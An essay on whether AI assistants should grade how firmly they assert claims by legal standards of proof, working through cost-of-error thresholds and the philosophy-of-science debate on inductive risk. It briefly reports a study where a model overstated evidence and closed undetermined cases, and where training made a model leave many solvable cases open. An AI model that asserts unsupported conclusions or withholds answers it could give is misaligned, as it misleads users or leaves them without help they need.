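# Should AI assistants tie how strongly they assert to graded standards of proof?

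## Legal standards of proof and the proposal to apply them to an AI's claims

A standard of proof is the degree of certainty that a judge or jury must reach before treating a disputed fact as established. Courts in the United States use several standards, and they require more certainty to send someone to prison than to order one company to pay another. An AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers questions in ordinary language, has a related problem. It often has some evidence for a claim but not enough to be certain, and it must still state the claim flatly, hedge it, or leave it out. One proposal is to use the legal standards to make that choice.

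### What courts require

*Standards of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Schwartz and Seaman, 2013) distinguishes several things that lawyers call the "burden of proof". The burden of production, which is fairly light, is the duty to bring enough evidence that a rational jury could find the fact. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge or jury, and whoever carries it loses if they fail. The standard of proof is how convinced the judge or jury must be. In a murder trial, the prosecution carries both burdens on the elements of the crime, so a defendant can offer no evidence and still be acquitted. In a civil suit, the plaintiff usually carries both, except for most "affirmative defenses", where the defendant relies on some further fact to escape liability.

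Courts need rules on the burden of proof because they cannot leave a case undecided. When the evidence is thin or contradictory, the burden determines which side loses. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), a paper on what language models would have to master to do legal work, calls this burden "a sophisticated mechanism for managing epistemic uncertainty".

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) illustrates the difference between the burden and the standard of proof, because it changed the standard while the burden and the evidence stayed the same. Sales representatives sued a food distributor for overtime pay, and the company answered that they were "outside salesmen", a group the overtime law exempts. The law put the burden of proving this on the company. The trial court held that the company had not proved it by "clear and convincing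 evidence" and awarded the overtime. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the lower, ordinary civil standard applied, and sent the case back without deciding whether the company met it.

American trials use three main standards of proof. The lowest, preponderance of the evidence, requires that a fact be more likely true than not, and it is the default in civil litigation. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, courts depart from it mainly when a statute sets a higher standard, when the Constitution requires one, or, in uncommon cases, when the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual.

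The middle tier, clear and convincing evidence, mostly applies in civil cases where a preponderance is not enough. The government must meet it to end a parent's rights over a child or to take away someone's citizenship. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), which began when a mother petitioned to have her son committed indefinitely to a mental hospital, the U.S. Supreme Court held that such a commitment also requires more than a preponderance. The Court described a standard of proof as a way to tell the fact-finder "the degree of confidence our society thinks he should have".

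Proof beyond a reasonable doubt is the highest standard, and the U.S. Constitution requires it for criminal convictions. In the leading case, *In re Winship* (1970), a New York court had sent a boy to a training school for up to six years on a preponderance of the evidence, and the U.S. Supreme Court reversed.

The tiers of proof are higher where a wrong finding would do more harm. Courts give them no official percentages, but Schwartz and Seaman report that federal judges who answered a survey in the early 1980s put them at about 55%, 75% and 90% on average.

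Lower standards apply before trial. Reasonable suspicion allows a police officer to stop someone briefly, and it requires specific facts that the officer can state, not just a hunch. Probable cause, which the Supreme Court has described as a "fair probability", allows an arrest or a search warrant. Meeting either standard justifies looking further but doesn't establish anything yet, so they are a poor model for an assistant's assertions but perhaps a decent one for its decision to run another search before answering. England and Wales use only two trial standards, the criminal one (the jury must be sure) and the civil balance of probabilities, and in 2008 the House of Lords rejected a third in between.

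### How firmly an assistant puts a claim

An AI assistant's answers are written by a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. The model can produce "the treaty dates from 1648" just as fluently without a source as with the document in its input. This section therefore distinguishes how likely a claim is to be true, given the information available to the assistant, from assertion strength, which is how firmly the assistant puts the claim. Assertion strength ranges from a flat statement, through wording such as "probably" or "I think, but check this", to abstention, where the assistant declines to answer or says that it does not know.

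Calibration is the match between how confident a speaker claims to be and how often the speaker is right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains on 80% of those days. Calibration can be checked only over many claims. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. One who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning may be perfectly calibrated but of little help in planning a particular day. Language models are often badly calibrated. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* describes their usual failing as overconfidence, meaning high certainty in wrong answers.

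An assistant can also identify the right answer without having enough evidence to state it as established. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested this on the files of real investigations into air accidents, vehicle defects and similar incidents, with the official conclusions removed. A model received a short brief and a list of neutral titles, and could request evidence over as many as fifteen rounds. It then either closed the case and named a cause, or left the case open and listed what was missing. On 64 test cases, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause 84% of the time. But 91% of its answers presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it, and it closed 17 of the 41 cases that the official investigators had left undetermined. Another language model judged what counted as overstatement, so the 91% figure is less certain. The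 count of 17 closures doesn't depend on that judge, because it comes from a comparison with the official reports.

One of the files concerned a small plane that failed to climb on two take-offs and hit trees on the third. A compression test after the accident found a weak cylinder, but the examiner worked without oversight and the maintenance records were missing, so the official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Gemini wrote that the precise mechanical reason could not be determined, but it still closed the case.

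Training can change this, but it can also make a model too reluctant to reach conclusions. Bi and colleagues trained a much smaller model on examples of careful investigations, and the share of its answers that overstated the evidence fell from 97% to 35%. But the trained model closed fewer than half of the solvable cases, down from 81% before training. A second round of training, which rewarded only the decision to close a case or leave it open, brought that share back to 81%, and the model still left 85% of the undetermined cases open. Any rule for when an assistant may speak plainly therefore has to take into account the true things it would stop the assistant from saying.

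### The proposal in two versions

A proposal that an AI "use legal standards of proof" could mean either of two schemes. In a labelling scheme, the assistant marks each claim with the highest standard that the evidence meets, whatever the stakes. In a gating scheme, the stakes determine which standard applies, and the assistant states a claim without qualification only if the evidence meets that standard.

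Suppose a well-calibrated assistant is 80% sure of three claims: a date in a pub quiz, that two medicines are safe to take together, and that a named person committed fraud. About four in five of the claims it holds this firmly are true. Suppose also, for illustration, that preponderance of the evidence requires more than 50% confidence, clear and convincing evidence requires 75%, and proof beyond reasonable doubt requires 90%. The quiz answer has to meet the lowest standard, and the claims about the medicines and the fraud have to meet the highest.

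| Claim held at 80% | Labelling version | Tier the stakes pick | Gating version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in a pub quiz | "Clear and convincing" | Preponderance | Flat statement |
| Two medicines are safe together | "Clear and convincing" | Beyond a reasonable doubt | No flat statement |
| A named person committed fraud | "Clear and convincing" | Beyond a reasonable doubt | No flat statement |

All three rows get the same label because the evidence is equally strong in each, but the gating version allows a flat statement in only one. If the assistant became less sure of the quiz date, say 55%, its label would drop to "preponderance", while the gating version would still produce a flat statement. From that statement, the user could tell that the evidence was good enough for the occasion, but not how good it was. A label roughly conveys how good the evidence is and leaves the user to work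 out whether "clear and convincing" is good enough for mixing medicines. An assistant could both gate flat statements and label whatever it says, but it would then have to judge both the evidence and the stakes correctly.

Gating is closer than labelling to what courts do. A civil jury that finds for the plaintiff applies only the standard it was given and does not add that the evidence would also have satisfied a criminal court. Labelling uses the courts' terms as a scale for rating claims.

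The gate also needs a rule for picking the tier, which the law doesn't supply, as the fraud row shows. The U.S. Supreme Court has required only a preponderance of the evidence for securities fraud in a civil suit, while a prosecutor must prove a fraud charge beyond a reasonable doubt. The tier for "this person committed fraud" therefore depends on what the court is about to do to the defendant, which the court knows. An assistant often doesn't know whether the user is settling an argument or about to publish the name. If it used the civil tier, it would state flatly that a named person was a fraudster when it was only 80% confident.

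The proposal also doesn't specify what an assistant should do when its evidence falls short of the standard. The gating version allows it to either hedge or abstain. In the medicines example, "probably safe, but ask a pharmacist" shares what the assistant knows, while "I can't say" withholds it. Courts don't face this choice, because the side with the burden of proof loses if it doesn't meet the standard. The closest equivalent for an assistant would be a default of not asserting a claim until there is enough evidence for it.

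Under that default, failing to prove a claim does not prove its opposite. *Annotated Defeasible Logic* (2017), a paper on formal systems for legal reasoning, discusses the rule that a defendant is not guilty unless someone proves responsibility beyond a reasonable doubt, and whether a court that acquits under this rule has also established "not guilty" beyond a reasonable doubt. It need not have. Similarly, if an assistant cannot meet the standard of proof for "these medicines are safe together", that does not show they are dangerous. The assistant may still be 80% confident that they are safe.

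### Legal tiers in use with AI systems

No AI developer appears to have adopted either version, though developers do ask their models to convey doubt. The April 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, lists "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). It attaches no grades to that instruction.

People who grade an AI assistant's answers have tended to use scales other than the legal standards of proof. Paxton's *Confidence Indicator* rates responses low, medium or high, even though Paxton is an AI assistant for legal work whose users would know those standards well. CEBMa's *Rules for Evidence Based AI Use*, a set of instructions from an organisation that promotes evidence-based management, has the AI state what kind of support an insight has, with separate grades for controlled trials and meta-analyses,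 a single study, expert opinion, and the model's own reasoning. These grades describe the type of evidence for a claim rather than how probable the claim is.

At least one set of instructions for AI coding agents uses a burden of proof without graded standards. *Agent Acceptance Grounding Prompts*, by neonwatty, has a section headed "Burden Of Proof" that requires the agent to assume a piece of software is still wrong until evidence proves otherwise, and not to accept passing tests or a confident summary as enough. The section does not specify how much evidence would overturn that presumption.

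Actual legal standards of proof appear in research on other kinds of system. Well before chat assistants, researchers in AI and law were building programs that argue from explicit rules, and in 2009 Thomas Gordon and Douglas Walton proposed giving each statement in such an argument its own proof standard. Later work, which *Annotated Defeasible Logic* extends, turned those standards into different degrees of provability within a logic. A conclusion counts as established only if the arguments for it meet its standard. Each standard depends on how arguments defeat one another, and a programmer assigns it in advance, so nobody has to estimate a probability such as 80%.

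More recently, *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) used the tiers to judge the tools that some American courts consult about whether a defendant will commit violence if released before trial. The paper treats preponderance and clear and convincing evidence as "analogical benchmarks" for how much confidence a "high-risk" label deserves, and concludes that the label often implies far more than the numbers behind it support. It does not claim that detention law requires any such threshold. This use of the tiers resembles the labelling version, except that outside critics apply them to a machine's output after the fact.

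*Legal standards of proof form a six-tier calibrated hierarchy* (March 2026), a page of AI-assisted research notes posted online by a software engineer, seems to be the closest anyone has come to suggesting the scheme for assistants. The notes compare the legal standards with nine frameworks for careful research and reporting, including ICD 203, the directive that sets the words US intelligence analysts use for different probabilities. Both ICD 203 and the legal standards match words to degrees of probability. Under ICD 203, analysts choose words according to their confidence, whereas the law sets the threshold according to the consequences of error. The notes list this legal principle as missing from all nine frameworks.

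## Setting the standard by the cost of error

Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *In re Winship* (1970) is the best-known judicial argument that the consequences of a mistake should determine the standard of proof. Harlan agreed with the majority that the New York court had applied too low a standard, and wrote separately to explain why standards should differ.

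The case suited that purpose because the choice of standard had probably decided the outcome. A judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. When the boy's lawyer pointed out that the evidence did not prove this beyond a reasonable doubt, the judge agreed but replied that the statute called for "a preponderance and a preponderance it is".

Harlan observed that a judge or jury can never be certain about a past event and can only form a belief about what probably happened, which will sometimes be wrong. A criminal court can convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one, and a stricter standard reduces wrongful convictions but increases wrongful acquittals. Harlan concluded that the choice of standard should reflect how bad each error is compared with the other. In a suit over money, a mistaken verdict for the plaintiff is generally no worse than one for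 the defendant, so "more likely than not" is enough. In a criminal trial, he thought, American society regards convicting the innocent as far worse than freeing the guilty.

In *Addington v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court used Harlan's account to choose a standard between those two. The man facing indefinite commitment to a mental hospital wanted the criminal standard. The Court agreed that a preponderance was too little, because he stood to lose much more from a mistake than the state did. But it rejected proof beyond a reasonable doubt for three reasons. Wrongly releasing someone who is seriously ill harms that person, unlike letting a guilty defendant go free. Doctors and relatives who keep watching a patient have chances to correct a wrongful commitment. And psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never meet the criminal standard, even for people who badly need care.

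Each of those reasons has a counterpart for an AI assistant. Silence about a medicine can hurt the person who asked. Some false answers are harder to catch and correct than others. A standard that the available evidence can never meet would stop the assistant from answering certain questions.

The assistant also can't avoid the trade-off that Harlan described. Stating more claims flatly makes more of its flat statements false, while stating fewer holds back more truths. A developer who uses a single cut-off for every subject has still weighted the two errors against each other, and has given them the same weights for quiz questions as for drug interactions. This is the main argument for the gating version.

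### From costs to a threshold

A short calculation turns the argument into a rule. Suppose that stating something true is worth 1 point, stating something false costs L points, and withholding the claim scores zero. L is the error-cost ratio: how many true statements it takes to make up for one false one. If the claim has probability p of being true, a flat statement gains 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. On average it is worth

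p − (1 − p)L.

The assistant should make the statement when this is above zero. Multiplying out gives p − L + pL > 0, so p(1 + L) > L, and therefore

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. When a false statement does as much harm as a true one does good, L is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The table shows how the threshold rises with L, and the average value of a flat statement to a well-calibrated assistant that is 80% sure.

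| Cost of a false statement (L) | Threshold (t) | Average value of a flat statement at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |
| 10 | about 91% | −1.2 |

Ratios of 1, 3 and 9 give 50%, 75% and 90%, the figures used for the three legal tiers in the example of the quiz date, the medicines and the fraud. These percentages are also close to the averages that federal judges gave in the survey from the early 1980s.

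The ratio of 10 comes from William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist who wrote that it is better that "ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If he meant that one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, a jury should convict only when it is more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure of guilt. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019) mention the English jurists John Fortescue, whose ratio of twenty to one gives about 95%, and Matthew Hale, whose ratio of five to one gives about 83%.

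The assistant in the example was 80% sure of each of its three claims. At that confidence, a flat statement is worthwhile only if a false claim loses less than four times what a true one gains. Out of a hundred such claims, eighty are true and twenty false. If they are quiz answers, with L at 1, stating them all gains 80 points and loses 20. If they are claims that two medicines are safe together, with L at 9, stating them all gains 80 and loses 180, so the assistant would have done better to state none. The same calculation rules out flatly stating the accusation of fraud.

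The weak point is the 9, because nobody has measured it. Someone has to judge how bad the errors are before the formula can be used. Some benchmarks for language models avoid this difficulty by stating the penalty or the threshold in the question.

### When withholding has a cost

Withholding scored zero in that calculation, but it can also do harm. The legal scholar John Kaplan addressed this in a 1968 article that Harlan cited, proposing to convict when the expected cost of acquitting is greater than that of convicting. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that Kaplan's formula doesn't presuppose utilitarianism. It does assume that one can put numbers on outcomes and compare them across people. The costs need not be economic. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, argues that judges should minimise "expected justice costs" and derives a threshold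 for finding guilt from this.

The general version of the rule gives a value to each of four outcomes: stating a true claim, stating a false one, withholding a true one and withholding a false one. Let a be how much better it is to withhold a false claim than to state it, and let b be how much better it is to state a true claim than to withhold it. The threshold is then

t = a/(a + b).

If withholding always scores zero, a is L, b is 1, and this is the earlier formula again.

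Now suppose that the person asking about the two medicines will go without a treatment they need if the assistant doesn't answer. A true statement that the combination is safe is still worth 1, and a false one is still worth −9. But withholding a true "safe" is now worth −2, while withholding a false one is worth 0. So a is 9, b is 3, and the threshold falls from 90% to 75%. An assistant that is 80% sure should now say that the medicines are safe together. Similarly, the court in *Addington* chose a standard below the criminal one partly because of the harm of leaving a sick person untreated.

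An assistant that isn't sure enough for a flat statement can usually hedge instead of staying silent. In the original medicines case, where silence is worth 0, suppose that "probably safe, but ask a pharmacist" gains 0.6 if the medicines are safe and loses only 1 if they are not, because most people will ask. The hedge is then better than silence once the assistant is more than 62.5% sure. The flat statement is better than the hedge only above about 95%, because it gains just 0.4 more when true and loses 8 more when false. A good hedge therefore raises the confidence needed for a flat statement, but it also lets the assistant share much of what it knows when it is 80% sure.

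The numbers in these examples are invented, but real data are sometimes available. Vars (2010), in *Toward a General Theory of Standards of Proof*, worked through disputes over whether someone who has died had the mental capacity to make a will. He takes the aim to be that the estate goes where that person wanted. Upholding a competent person's will does this, so it scores 1. Upholding the will of someone who lacked capacity scores 0, on a pessimistic assumption. If the court throws out the will, the estate follows the default rules of inheritance, which four studies of wills found matched what people wanted in 20% to 31% of cases. With the highest figure, throwing out a will scores 0.31 whether or not the person was competent. Then a is 0.69, b is 0.31, and a court should throw out a will only if it is at least 69% sure that the person lacked capacity.

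Courts have no 69% standard, so they have to choose between a preponderance of the evidence, which Vars takes as 50%, and clear and convincing evidence, which he takes as 75%. Which is better depends on the cases that fall between the two. If those cases are spread evenly, 37.5% of the people in them were competent. Upholding all their wills carries out at least 37.5% of their wishes, while throwing them out carries out at most 31%, so the higher standard is better. If most of the cases were close to 75%, the lower standard would be better.

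An assistant that can estimate a probability doesn't have to make this choice, because it can use 69%. The argument therefore supports a threshold that varies with the stakes, but it gives no reason to have exactly three thresholds. Three tiers may still be useful as a rough setting when nobody can estimate L precisely.

### High stakes can lower the standard

More serious subjects don't always need more proof, because the threshold depends on how bad each error is relative to the other, not on how bad both are overall. Kaplow (2012) makes this point in *Burden of Proof* against the usual defence of the criminal standard. High stakes make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals worse, and if both become worse by the same factor, the threshold stays the same. If a false statement does 90 units of harm and a true one does 10 units of good, the threshold is 90%, just as it is for 9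 and 1.

Kaplow illustrates this with medicine. A doctor deciding whether to operate considers how likely the patient is to have the disease, how much the operation helps those who need it, and how much it harms those who don't. Kaplow argues that it would be absurd to decide by asking whether the disease is more than 50% likely, or by declaring it better to leave ten sick people untreated than to operate on one healthy person. Similarly, a regulator may approve a drug that helps fewer than half of the patients who take it, if the benefit is large and the side effects are mild.

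Warnings are the clearest example of how an assistant can set its standard of proof by the harm an error would do. Suppose a needless alarm does one unit of harm and failing to mention a real danger does 19. If p is the probability of danger, the expected harm is 19p from staying silent and 1 − p from warning. The assistant should warn when 19p is greater than 1 − p, which is when p is above 5%.

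In the medicines example, if the threshold for saying "these are safe together" without qualification is 90%, an assistant that is 80% sure isn't sure enough to say it. It does have enough doubt to warn the user, since a 20% chance that the combination is unsafe is four times the 5% needed for a warning.

The 5% threshold is for giving a warning, not for stating flatly that the danger exists. An assistant that said "these medicines are dangerous together" whenever it saw a 5% chance of harm could be wrong nineteen times out of twenty. It should say that they may interact, which accurately describes its evidence. Here the harm an error could do determines whether the assistant raises the subject, but the wording still has to match the probability.

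The law's low standards for police stops and search warrants fit the same pattern. Like a warning, a stop leads only to further checking. A mistaken stop may delay an innocent person for a few minutes, while a mistaken conviction may imprison them for years.

Pi and colleagues quote a California appeals court that accepted Blackstone's ratio for criminal trials but rejected it in child-protection cases. The court trusted that few people would let ten child molesters continue abusing children to spare one innocent parent some therapy sessions.

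### A cost ratio does not fix the ratio of errors

An assistant that uses a ratio of 9 will not necessarily hold back nine truths for every falsehood it states, and DeKay's *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) explains why. A jury that convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 91% could produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, including one in which most errors are convictions of the innocent. The ratio depends on how many defendants are guilty and on how well the jury can tell them apart from the innocent.

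The same thing happens with a perfectly calibrated assistant that has a threshold of 90%. Given a thousand claims that are each 95% likely, it states all of them, including fifty that are false. Given a thousand claims that are each 80% likely, it states none of them and so holds back 800 truths. Both decisions are right if a true statement earns one point and a false one loses nine, since stating the first thousand earns 950 points and loses 450, while stating the second would earn 800 and lose 1,800.

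DeKay concludes that the threshold is sound and that the problem is the wish for a fixed ratio of errors. He also defends Harlan, whose critics took him to be promising many more wrongful acquittals than wrongful convictions. Harlan claimed only that a lower standard would shift the balance toward wrongful convictions, which is true. Similarly, a developer can't check whether an assistant's L is right just by counting the two kinds of error, because the counts depend partly on how hard the questions were.

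Pi and colleagues think Blackstone's sentence could be about either the costs or the numbers of errors, and they prefer to read it as being about costs. They would define reasonable doubt as the standard that minimises the expected social cost of false convictions and false acquittals. They argue that one advantage of this definition is that people can investigate what wrongful verdicts cost, whereas a ratio of errors is only a preference.

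Pi and colleagues also answer DeKay's objection to the short formula, which uses only the costs of the two errors and sets the value of both correct verdicts at zero. DeKay thinks this is illegitimate because a scale of value, like the Celsius scale, has no natural zero. Pi and colleagues reply that the cost of convicting an innocent person already is the lost benefit of acquitting them, so counting that benefit again would count it twice. The reply works only if each "cost" is a difference in value between two outcomes, as a and b are in the general formula, rather than a number assigned to the error without considering the value of the alternative.

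Pi and colleagues take another of his objections more seriously, which is that a threshold minimises actual harm only if the decision-maker's confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose an assistant reports 90% confidence but is right only 75% of the time. With L at 9, a flat statement would break even if the reported confidence were accurate, but it actually loses 1.5 points on average. They answer that the gap will sometimes be too small to matter, and that a method that tends to reduce harm can be worth using even if it doesn't always succeed. How much this answer helps an assistant depends on how well calibrated it is.

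### Effects beyond the single answer

All of these calculations assume a fixed set of cases. Kaplow objects that the standard of proof also affects which cases arise. A lower standard deters more harmful acts, because people expect to be held liable for them more often. But it also discourages harmless and useful acts, as when doctors avoid risky patients for fear of being sued. The best standard depends on the size of those two effects, neither of which is part of judging whether a particular defendant probably did it.

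A higher standard of proof can even increase the number of wrongful findings. If it weakens deterrence, people commit more harmful acts, the police open more investigations, and more innocent people come under suspicion. Each of them is less likely to lose at trial, but there may be enough of them to raise the total.

Something similar could happen with an assistant, although its users respond to its reliability and not to the threat of a penalty. Suppose that users check its flat statements and catch half of the false ones before any harm is done. Then they learn that it speaks flatly only when it is at least 90% sure, and they stop checking. Each false statement now does twice as much harm, so L rises from 9 to 18 and the right threshold rises from 90% to about 95%. The threshold should fall if users respond to a refusal by asking a less careful source, because withholding a true claim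 then does them more harm and withholding a false one protects them less.

These effects make L harder to estimate, but the argument for a threshold still holds. Kaplow himself makes an exception for decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a driver or approve a drug. For these decisions, the best rule is close to the one doctors use, and weighs the probability that the conduct is harmful against the harm and benefit of allowing it. An assistant's answer about two medicines is mostly a decision of this kind, because the user's next action is what matters.

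Another problem is how finely to adjust the standard. Erik Lillquist, a legal scholar, defends the vagueness of "reasonable doubt" because it lets jurors fit the standard to each case. Pi and colleagues doubt that jurors do this well, since mock jurors who see the same facts apply very different standards. They also expect the ratio of the harm from a false conviction to the harm from a false acquittal to vary less than the stakes do, because both harms tend to rise with the seriousness of the crime. The Supreme Court has refused to set standards case by case. It reasoned in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), in a passage DeKay quotes, that both sides need to know before the hearing how the risk of error will be divided.

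The legal scholar Laurence Tribe raised the further worry that when the same person judges both the evidence and the costs, their view of the costs may distort how they see the evidence. Vars replies that this is a reason to set the standard in advance rather than do without one. The worry also applies to an assistant if a single model estimates both p and L while composing an answer. A developer could instead fix L ahead of time for classes of claims, such as drug interactions or accusations against named people. The assistant would then apply the same threshold to a fraud allegation in a private argument as to one that a newspaper was about to print.

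## Whether stakes belong in what is said or only in what is done

A developer who sets the error-cost ratio for drug interactions decides how much risk of a mistake every user should accept. That may not be the developer's decision to make. A weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and lets each listener decide whether to carry an umbrella or move a wedding indoors. The rival view to graded standards holds that an assistant should likewise report a calibrated probability and let the person who will bear the consequences weigh them, so that the stakes affect what the user does but not what the assistant says.

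Philosophers of science argued over the same question in the 1950s, about scientists.

### Accepting a claim or reporting its probability

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid moral judgments, because their work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses, and no evidence ever makes a hypothesis certain. To accept one, a scientist must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should be much surer before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question. He thought scientists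 should make such judgments openly, since those who ignore them still make them, but haphazardly.

Rudner's argument is the gating version applied to science. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires knowing how bad a mistake would be, and concluded that scientists should therefore not accept hypotheses at all. His example was the claim that a batch of vaccine is free of active polio virus. The claim doesn't specify how the vaccine will be used. A physician may want to give it to a child, and a veterinarian to a pet monkey. The same evidence could be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a single verdict will be wrong for one of them. The strictest standard anyone might need would be too strict for everyone with less to lose. Jeffrey's solution was to give the physician and the veterinarian the probability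 and let each decide.

Jeffrey also compared belief with action. Someone who is fairly sure that the ice on a lake will hold must still either step onto it or stay off, so they need a threshold for how sure they must be to skate. But a speaker can say "about 80%", so it is less clear that speech needs a threshold. This is probably the best argument for keeping stakes out of what an assistant says.

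### What the tiers leave out

Both versions of the proposal leave out information that a probability would give. Under gating, a flat statement of a quiz date means the assistant is more than 50% sure, while "these medicines are safe together" means it is more than 90% sure, yet the two sentences sound equally firm. Suppose a user relies on the quiz date for a bet that wins $1 if the date is right and loses $4 if it is wrong. If the assistant was only 55% sure, the user loses $1.25 on average and could not have known this from the wording.

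A different problem with labelling is that users can't tell from a label whether a claim is likely enough for them to act on. With tiers starting at 50%, 75% and 90%, claims held with 55% and 74% confidence both get the label "preponderance". Suppose a user would gain one point by acting on a true claim and lose two by acting on a false one, so that their own threshold is about 67%. On average, they would gain 0.22 points by acting on the 74% claim and lose 0.35 points by acting on the 55% claim.

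If the claims with this label are spread evenly between 50% and 75%, then 62.5% of them are true, and a user who acts on all of them loses an average of 0.125 points per claim. With only the label, their best choice is to act on none. If they had the probabilities, they could act on the third of the claims that lie above 67% and gain an average of 0.125 points on each. A user can work out the label from a probability but can't do the reverse. Only a user whose threshold is exactly 50%, 75% or 90% is sure to lose nothing by having the label instead of the probability.

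This assumes the assistant's probabilities are well calibrated. If they aren't, a precise figure such as 74% may only make a poor estimate look reliable.

### Whether a probability is free of the stakes

Rudner had expected an answer like Jeffrey's. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, so the report still requires a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he considered the objection one of the most serious against his view and admitted that the difficulties might be fatal to it.

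A wrong probability can do harm, and how much depends on the stakes. If an assistant reports 80% when its evidence supports only 70%, a user who needs at least 75% to act will act when they shouldn't, while a user who needs only 50% will do what they would have done anyway. High stakes are a reason to search longer before giving a number, or to give a range, but this doesn't mean the number itself should change. An assistant that said 60% because the subject was medicine, when its evidence supported 80%, would be misreporting that evidence.

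Heather Douglas makes a more practical objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She argues that scientists run "inductive risk", the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, long before they have a result to report. Her example is laboratory research on whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in animals. Undosed animals get cancer too, so the researchers must decide how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals counts as an effect. A stricter cut-off gives fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both errors. The officials who later use the result never see most such choices, so they can't apply their own values to them.

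Douglas adds that people treat a scientist's word as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for the harm that foreseeable errors do. She doesn't let values count as evidence, though. The harm a mistake would do affects how much risk of error to take, but not how likely a hypothesis is to be true.

An assistant makes similar choices before it arrives at "80%", such as which sources to search, when to stop searching, and which of two conflicting studies to trust. A user who receives only the number can't undo those choices.

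*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) answers that scientists can weaken a claim until it carries almost no risk of error. If the evidence on dioxins is mixed, they can report the range of results that different methods give, say what follows if one accepts a certain error rate, or say only that harm is possible given what is known. Betz says a sufficiently hedged claim can be established "beyond reasonable doubt", as firmly as the fact that Africa is larger than Australia. He wants scientists to hedge this way because he thinks that elected bodies in a democracy should choose which risks to run, and that private people shouldn't have to rely on findings shaped by someone else's morals.

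An assistant that followed Betz's idea would hold everything it says to a single high standard. It would then have to make weaker claims whenever its evidence was weaker.

Douglas had already objected to this kind of answer in a 2009 book that Betz quotes. A statement of uncertainty can itself be inaccurate, and she thinks deciding that it is accurate enough is a moral decision. Betz replies that his argument would fail only if every hedged claim carried a substantial risk of error, and that many plainly don't. He seems right, but the safest claims may also be the least useful. "It is possible that these medicines interact" is true of almost any two medicines we know little about. Someone must decide how far a claim can be weakened before it stops helping, and that depends partly on what people need it for. Betz takes seriously the worry that policymakers might ignore overly cautious advice,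 though he notes that his critics offer little evidence that they do.

Other critics focus on the wording. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion partly by examining the form in which advisers have to report their results. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies to Betz, who had presented the UN's climate panel as a model of careful hedging, by arguing that the panel still has to "translate" its claims. An assistant makes the same kind of translation whenever it turns a probability of 72% into "probably" or "likely".

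Jeffrey still has defenders, including Hatchwell in *Individual values and inductive risk*. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, questions whether the argument from inductive risk applies to an idealised reasoner who assigns probabilities perfectly. Even if it doesn't, an assistant differs from that reasoner because it has to choose its words and stop searching at some point.

### Flat sentences and users who won't do the sum

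Ordinary speech is a bigger problem for the rival view than Rudner's regress. A page-long answer may contain forty claims, and hardly anyone wants to read forty percentages. Jeffrey conceded that physics books list Maxwell's equations as laws, without a probability beside each. An assistant also has to state most of its claims flatly, so there is some probability above which it stops attaching a number, and any such cut-off implies an error-cost ratio. The rival view can make fewer decisions depend on a threshold, but it can't remove the threshold.

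Many users also can't or won't weigh the probability against the stakes. Someone who reads "80% likely to be safe" may think those are good odds, even when a mistake would do nine times as much harm as a correct answer would do good. The assistant may know more than the user about the consequences of a mistake.

An assistant can tell the user what is at stake without changing the probability it states. For example, it can say that a drug combination is probably safe, that the danger if it isn't would be internal bleeding, and that a pharmacist can check. The user can then weigh the risk and still make the decision themselves. How well this works depends on whether people understand "probably" as the assistant meant it.

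### The stakes for an unknown reader

Jeffrey allowed scientists one alternative to reporting a probability, which was to decide separately for each use of the hypothesis. Someone writing a journal article can't do that for every reader. An assistant in a conversation sometimes can, because the user may have just described their prescriptions, or the assistant can ask whether they are about to take the medicines. Jeffrey's objection is therefore weaker against gating in a private conversation than in an encyclopedia.

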